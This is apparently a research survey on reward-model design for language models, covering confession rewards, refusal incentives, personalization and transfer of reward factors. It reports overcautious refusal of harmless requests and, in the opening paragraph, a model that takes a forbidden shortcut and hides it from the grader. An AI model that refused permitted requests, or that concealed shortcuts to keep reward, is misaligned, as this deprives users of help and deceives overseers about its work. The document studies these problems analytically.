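Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut, and its answer gets 1 point because the grader doesn't notice. If one reward covered both the answer and the model's report of how it got there, and the model lost that point by admitting the shortcut, it would score higher by hiding it. With separate rewards, the answer keeps its point and an honest confession gets another. The confession reward therefore doesn't discourage the shortcut, though it can help a developer find out about it. Training this way also requires a grader that can tell whether the confession is true.

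### Harmlessness and the appeal of refusing

For harmlessness, the easy way to score well is to refuse, as Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only reward models showed. Suppose a policy starts by refusing 5% of harmless requests, and the total reward gives a refusal 1 point more than an answer. The formula for the ideal trained policy then predicts the following refusal rates:

| Penalty for drift (β) | Harmless requests refused |
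|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

A helpfulness factor can offset that point only through its reward on the harmless requests themselves, however large its reward on other requests is.

Actual policies have shown smaller effects, but they still matter. Liu's assistant for financial advisers at one stage refused 8% of requests unnecessarily, and OpenAI's chatbot trained on human safety ratings refused 15% of harmless requests. Liu's remedy combined extra examples of helpful answers with a stronger penalty for drift, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Rule-Based Rewards change the incentive itself by ranking a refusal highest only where the chatbot should refuse, so refusing everything is no longer an easy way to earn reward.

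## Reusing factors across tasks, users and models

Labelling and auditing an honesty factor take a lot of work, so developers would like to reuse it. They might apply it to new prompts, give it a different weight for a new user, or move it to another base model. Each kind of reuse needs its own evidence that the factor still works.

| What is new | What has to be learned | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
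| The prompts | Nothing | The factor still detects its quality in unfamiliar subjects, languages and styles |
| The user | A few weights | The user's own weights predict their choices better than average weights or another user's weights |
| The base model | A new direction, because the representation space is different | The new scores match the old ones on the same answers and pass the same audits |

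### New prompts

A factor can fail on new prompts because it has learned cues found only in its training prompts. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained on English preferences about legal advice. During training, the model's representations of good and bad English answers moved apart, but those of good and bad Korean answers stayed mixed together. The paper's method, DIAL, also trains the model to represent the two languages alike, and with it the good and bad Korean answers separated too.

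Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured how well a reward direction transfers between two public datasets. PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Community Alignment contains feedback from 15,000 people in five countries. The researchers fitted one direction to each dataset, with h supplied by the same frozen Skywork reward model. On new pairs from Community Alignment, the direction fitted to that dataset ranked 70.5% correctly, compared with 63.6% for Skywork's original head and 59.8% for the direction fitted to PRISM. The PRISM direction did better than chance, but a developer would have ranked more pairs correctly by keeping the original head.

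Comparing the vectors would have predicted this poorly, because the two directions have a cosine of only 0.03 even though their scores correlate at 0.61. Eldagla and colleagues also split the Community Alignment users into halves and fitted a direction to each half. The cosine between these directions was 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92, and one half's direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did. A test of reuse should therefore compare scores, since the angle between two directions doesn't determine how their scores correlate.

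### New users

Ordinary reward models often predict individual tastes poorly, and larger ones aren't reliably better. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter reward model scored below a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three subject areas, for example 67.1% against 75.0% on society and culture. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models trained to judge personalised answers reached a rank correlation of about 0.3 with human ratings, although the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

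Low-rank methods assume that a few shared factors underlie everyone's tastes and that people differ only in how they weight them:

r_u(x, y) = Σₖ w_uk · Rₖ(x, y).

Here u is the user, Rₖ is a shared factor and w_uk is the user's weight on it. If h has 4,096 entries and there are eight factors, a new user needs eight weights instead of a separate head with 4,096. Nobody names the factors in advance. As with other factors learned from preferences alone, many different sets fit the data equally well.

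Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn the factors from one group of users and then fit only the weights for new users. Using an average of fewer than four examples per user, they reported 71.0% accuracy on new PRISM users, compared with 61.0% for a single reward shared by everyone.

Eldagla and colleagues later found a fault in LoRe's released code. It stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A reward could therefore identify the chosen answer from its punctuation. When they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the same as the original reward model's. LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence that the fault had affected their published numbers. It is unclear how much of the published 71.0% depends on the fault, since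 the faulty code gave Eldagla and colleagues a much higher figure.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method, PReF, on people. It learned the factors from simulated users with preferences such as long or short answers. GPT-4 described what the highest- and lowest-scoring answers had in common, using labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". None of this involved honesty or harmlessness.

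PReF learns a new user's weights by asking them to choose between pairs of answers, each time picking the pair for which their choice is most uncertain given their earlier ones. In simulations, 15 such questions were as useful as more than 40 random ones. In the human study, 28 volunteers each made 15 choices so that PReF could learn their weights, then made 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalised version. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

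Volunteers in the study didn't see answers personalised for someone else. If most of them liked more informal answers, for example, a single change applied to everyone could also have beaten GPT-4o's defaults. The paper's PRISM results don't settle this, because Shenfeld and colleagues had to add simulated judgments to the dataset. Their method needs many people to judge the same pair of answers, but in PRISM different people judge different prompts.

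### Separating shared tastes from personal ones

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, includes the missing comparison. It splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

r_u = h · V(w̄ + δ_u).

The columns of V are the shared factors' directions, w̄ holds the shared weights, and δ_u is user u's deviation from those weights. Vw̄ is a single direction for the whole population, and V(w̄ + δ_u) is the direction for user u. The change in accuracy when every δ_u is set to zero measures how much the deviations contribute.

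Reward Basis Decomposition allows negative weights, whereas LoRe's must be non-negative and sum to 1. With a single factor that measures length, Reward Basis Decomposition can give a weight of +1 to someone who likes long answers and −1 to someone who dislikes them, but LoRe has to give both a weight of 1. In a test with one factor and simulated users with opposing tastes, LoRe was right 50.9% of the time and Reward Basis Decomposition 89.0%.

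Those simulated users also tested whether the method can find personal tastes when they exist. The researchers gave each of 60 users a planted direction, made from likes and dislikes among ten concepts, and had all of them judge the same pool of answers. On one split of the data, a single shared direction predicted 52.2% of choices, while each user's own fitted direction predicted 91.1%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. But the method matched only about half of the users to the right planted direction.

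On real people, the personal parts added nothing measurable. With 200 Community Alignment users and a median of 225 pairs each, the full model beat the original reward model by 3.0 points. Setting every δ_u to zero changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. On both datasets, a user's own direction did no better than another user's. The researchers then tried 60 people whose choices had played no part in fitting the factors:

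| Reward | Accuracy on new users |
|---|---|
| Original head | 63.8% |
| Shared direction only | 66.6% |
| Adapted with 5 pairs per user | 65.4% |
| Adapted with 50 pairs per user | 66.1% |

The shared direction carried over to new people, and adapting it to them made it slightly worse.

People's tastes may still differ. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in PRISM's real representations, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the dataset has enough pairs to detect a preference of that strength. But the planted signal was half as long as a typical difference between two answers. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, such a difference has only about 1/64 of its length along any given random direction, so the signal was about 32 times as large as that component. The researchers could have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that depend on the subject.

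Only the study's comparison with named concepts bears directly on factuality and safety. The shared direction had a cosine of 0.035 with a factuality direction and 0.030 with a safety direction, and only the first was distinguishable from chance. The original head's cosines with the same two directions were 0.46 and 0.42. The concept directions may be unreliable. The safety direction had a cosine of 0.98 with one for "values", and when two language models each wrote example texts for six other concepts, the two directions for each concept had an average cosine of only 0.67.

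### Experts that specialise

The methods above give a user the same weights for every prompt. A mixture-of-experts reward model instead varies the weights with the prompt, using a gating network like ArmoRM's. The model's heads are called experts, and πₖ(x) is the weight on expert k for prompt x. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* whether experts can become distinct and recognisable when they learn only from preference pairs.

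Write Δₖ for the chosen answer's lead in expert k's score. The basic loss is

L_pref = −log Σₖ πₖ(x) · σ(Δₖ),

averaged over pairs. Trained this way, the gate spreads its weight almost evenly and the experts behave alike. Wang and colleagues therefore add three regularisers, where H is entropy and K the number of experts:

- Local sparsity, L_sparse = the average over prompts of H(π(x)) / log K, favours using few experts for each prompt.
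- Global balance, L_balance = −H(π̄) / log K, favours using all the experts across a batch. Here π̄ is the average of the weights over the batch.
- Expert diversity, L_div = the average over pairs of experts of corr(Δᵢ, Δⱼ)², penalises experts whose judgments rise and fall together.

For a question about electron shells, the gate gave the five experts weights of 0.967, 0.025, 0.007, 0 and 0. The entropy of these weights divided by log 5 is about 0.10, compared with 1 for five equal weights. The weights would also be sparse if one expert handled every prompt, as happened in runs without the balance term.

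The first test used Reddit questions from four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The models had five experts and were not given the category labels. Purity is the share of prompts from an expert's main category among the 50 prompts on which that expert had its highest weights. Specialisation is how many points more accurate an expert is in its main category than the average expert.

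| | Accuracy | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 70.7% | – | – |
| Experts without regularisers | 72.9% | 60.8% | −0.4 |
| Experts with regularisers | 70.2% | 84.8% | 5.6 |

The regularisers lower accuracy by 2.7 points, leaving it 2.5 points below that of MiCRo, another mixture-of-experts method. Purity also seems to vary considerably between runs. The figures above are averages of three runs, but a single run without regularisers reached 74.4% purity. Doubling the weights on sparsity and balance lowered purity from 85.6% to 54.8%, also in single runs, so these weights need to be chosen carefully.

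Wang and colleagues tested steering on a dataset in which the better answer depends on a stated attribute, such as clarity or creativity. They trained ten experts with the attribute written in the prompt and picked the expert most associated with each attribute. They then removed the attribute from the prompt and manually raised that expert's weight. At full weight, the expert corrected over 60% of the choices the model got wrong without it. An expert unrelated to the attribute might correct about half of them by chance, and randomly chosen experts did change many choices. Stronger evidence is that the regularised model made few new errors and that choosing the expert by its associations worked better than choosing at random.

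### What the experts stand for

When Wang and colleagues trained 20 experts on a general preference dataset, the experts corresponded mainly to tasks and subjects. One expert, which a language model described as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", was 32 points more accurate on its prompts than the average expert. Three experts handled requests for harmful or illegal help, and two handled questions with a false or absurd premise. These five are the closest to harmlessness and factuality, but their accuracy advantages were only 3 to 8 points, compared with an average of 15 for all 20.

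The experiment shows that regularisers can separate experts by the kind of prompt, but its evidence about honesty or harmlessness is indirect. An expert for harmful requests scores the answers to those requests, which doesn't make it a harmlessness factor. Its description doesn't show whether it gives the highest scores to refusals, careful explanations or something else.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, raise this objection to their own earlier method. The gate's weights show which prompts an expert receives, but not how it judges the answers. They propose measuring each expert's contribution contrast instead:

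cₖ = πₖ(x) · |rₖ(x, chosen) − rₖ(x, rejected)|.

Suppose expert A has a weight of 0.9 and scores the two answers 0.1 apart, while expert B has a weight of 0.1 and scores them 3 apart. Their contrasts, weight times score difference, are 0.09 and 0.30. B contributes more than three times as much to the choice as A, so someone looking only at the weights would wrongly credit A.

The researchers used the pairs with the largest contrasts to describe each expert, and also applied the three regularisers to the contrasts instead of the weights. On Reddit data, they compared ways of selecting pairs within the same model. The expert and the full model preferred the same answer in 93.4% of pairs selected by contrast and 77.9% of those selected by weight. This is partly because an expert that contributes a lot to a decision will usually agree with it. Removing the expert reversed the model's choice in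 7.9% of pairs selected by contrast and 8.3% of those selected by weight, so selecting by contrast was no better on that test. On the general preference dataset, experts trained on contrasts were only 1.7 points more accurate on their own pairs than other experts were, compared with 17.8 points for the earlier method.

### Reweighting the experts

Wang and colleagues also tested whether distinct experts are easier to recombine. They froze the experts trained on general preferences and adjusted only the gate, using 50 examples of a new attribute. The table gives accuracy after adaptation for the average of seven attributes and for two of them individually, with the change in brackets.

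| | Average | Humour | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head, not adapted | 45.15% | 30.16% | 85.92% |
| Experts without regularisers | 53.47% (+9.57) | 36.51% (+6.75) | 89.20% (+7.51) |
| Experts with regularisers | 72.10% (+25.81) | 80.56% (+50.80) | 83.57% (+4.70) |
| SARM | 64.11% (+15.33) | 83.73% (+50.40) | 57.28% (−14.55) |
| ArmoRM | 42.87% (+0.63) | 14.29% (0.00) | 81.69% (0.00) |

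The average gain of 25.81 points comes mostly from humour, creativity and storytelling. These attributes started well below 50% because the general reward tended to prefer the other answer. A reward that starts at 30% would gain 20 points just by choosing at random. On factual accuracy, the regularised experts gained less than the unregularised ones and ended below a single unadapted head. ArmoRM hardly changed. Its named ratings don't cover humour, and reweighting them can't add a missing factor.

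The advantage also depends on the training data. When the experts learned from LMArena, a different preference dataset, the regularised model reached 79.2% after adaptation and the unregularised one 78.7%. Policies trained against an adapted reward won slightly more comparisons than policies trained against the original, 53.0% to 45.5% for creativity. But the creativity gap is 15 prompts out of 200, which could easily be chance.

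These gains are consistent with the lack of personal directions in PRISM and Community Alignment, because an attribute such as humour is a much clearer target than a person. In a test with five simulated users, the regularised experts gained only 2.5 points.

Fitting a reward to one person can also damage qualities that shouldn't vary between users. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) fine-tuned a separate reward model for each user and found that safety and reasoning got substantially worse on two datasets and stayed about the same on a third. With separate factors, developers can guard against this by fixing the weights on harmlessness and factuality and letting users change only the rest. This works only if the adjustable factors don't carry safety information.

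### New base models

Developers can't copy a head directly to another model, because its weights are specific to the coordinates of one model's representation h. One option is to map one model's representation space onto the other's.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) connects two models by running both on the same neutral texts and fitting a linear map with an offset:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

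This map can carry a steering vector δ from model A to model B. The offset cancels, so the new vector is Mδ.

A reward head multiplies the activations instead of being added to them, so it needs a map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting this into the old reward gives

w_A·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw_A)·h_B + w_A·c.

The new head is Nᵀw_A, and the last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect comparisons. Suppose w_A = (1, 0.5), N has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0), and c is zero. The new head is then (1, 1, 1). An answer with h_B = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) corresponds to h_A = (0.7, 0.6), and both heads give it a reward of 1.0.

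In practice, these maps are approximate. Because they are fitted to reproduce h as a whole, they can fit well overall and still lose a quality on which answers differ only slightly. Model B must also represent the quality in a way that the map can match to model A. The transferred head therefore needs its own audit with labelled pairs.

Directions for simpler concepts have transferred well between models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) mapped vectors for individual words between language models from different families, using coordinates based on how activations affect each model's output. Late in the network, the mapped vector identified the right word among 2,500 candidates at least 96.9% of the time. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used a smaller model's directions to steer Gemma-2-9B towards writing in capitals, mentioning dogs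 or speaking French. Honesty is far less tied to particular words than these concepts, and researchers don't appear to have tested such a transfer on a reward factor.

Merging weights requires no map between models that share an ancestor, because their coordinates are still similar. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) combines a text reward model with a model that also processes images. One of its techniques, task arithmetic, adds the weight changes from reward training to the other model's weights. This transfers the whole reward without separating honesty from the rest. *UMM-RM* (2025) merges the experts of a single reward model into one ordinary network to make the reward harder to exploit, which leaves no separate experts to inspect or reuse.

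If a developer can still run the old reward model, a more direct option is to have it score a large set of answers on honesty, then train a new head to predict those scores from the new model's h, as ArmoRM does with ratings. This needs no new human labels and works for any pair of models, but the new head will also learn the old factor's mistakes, including any leakage.
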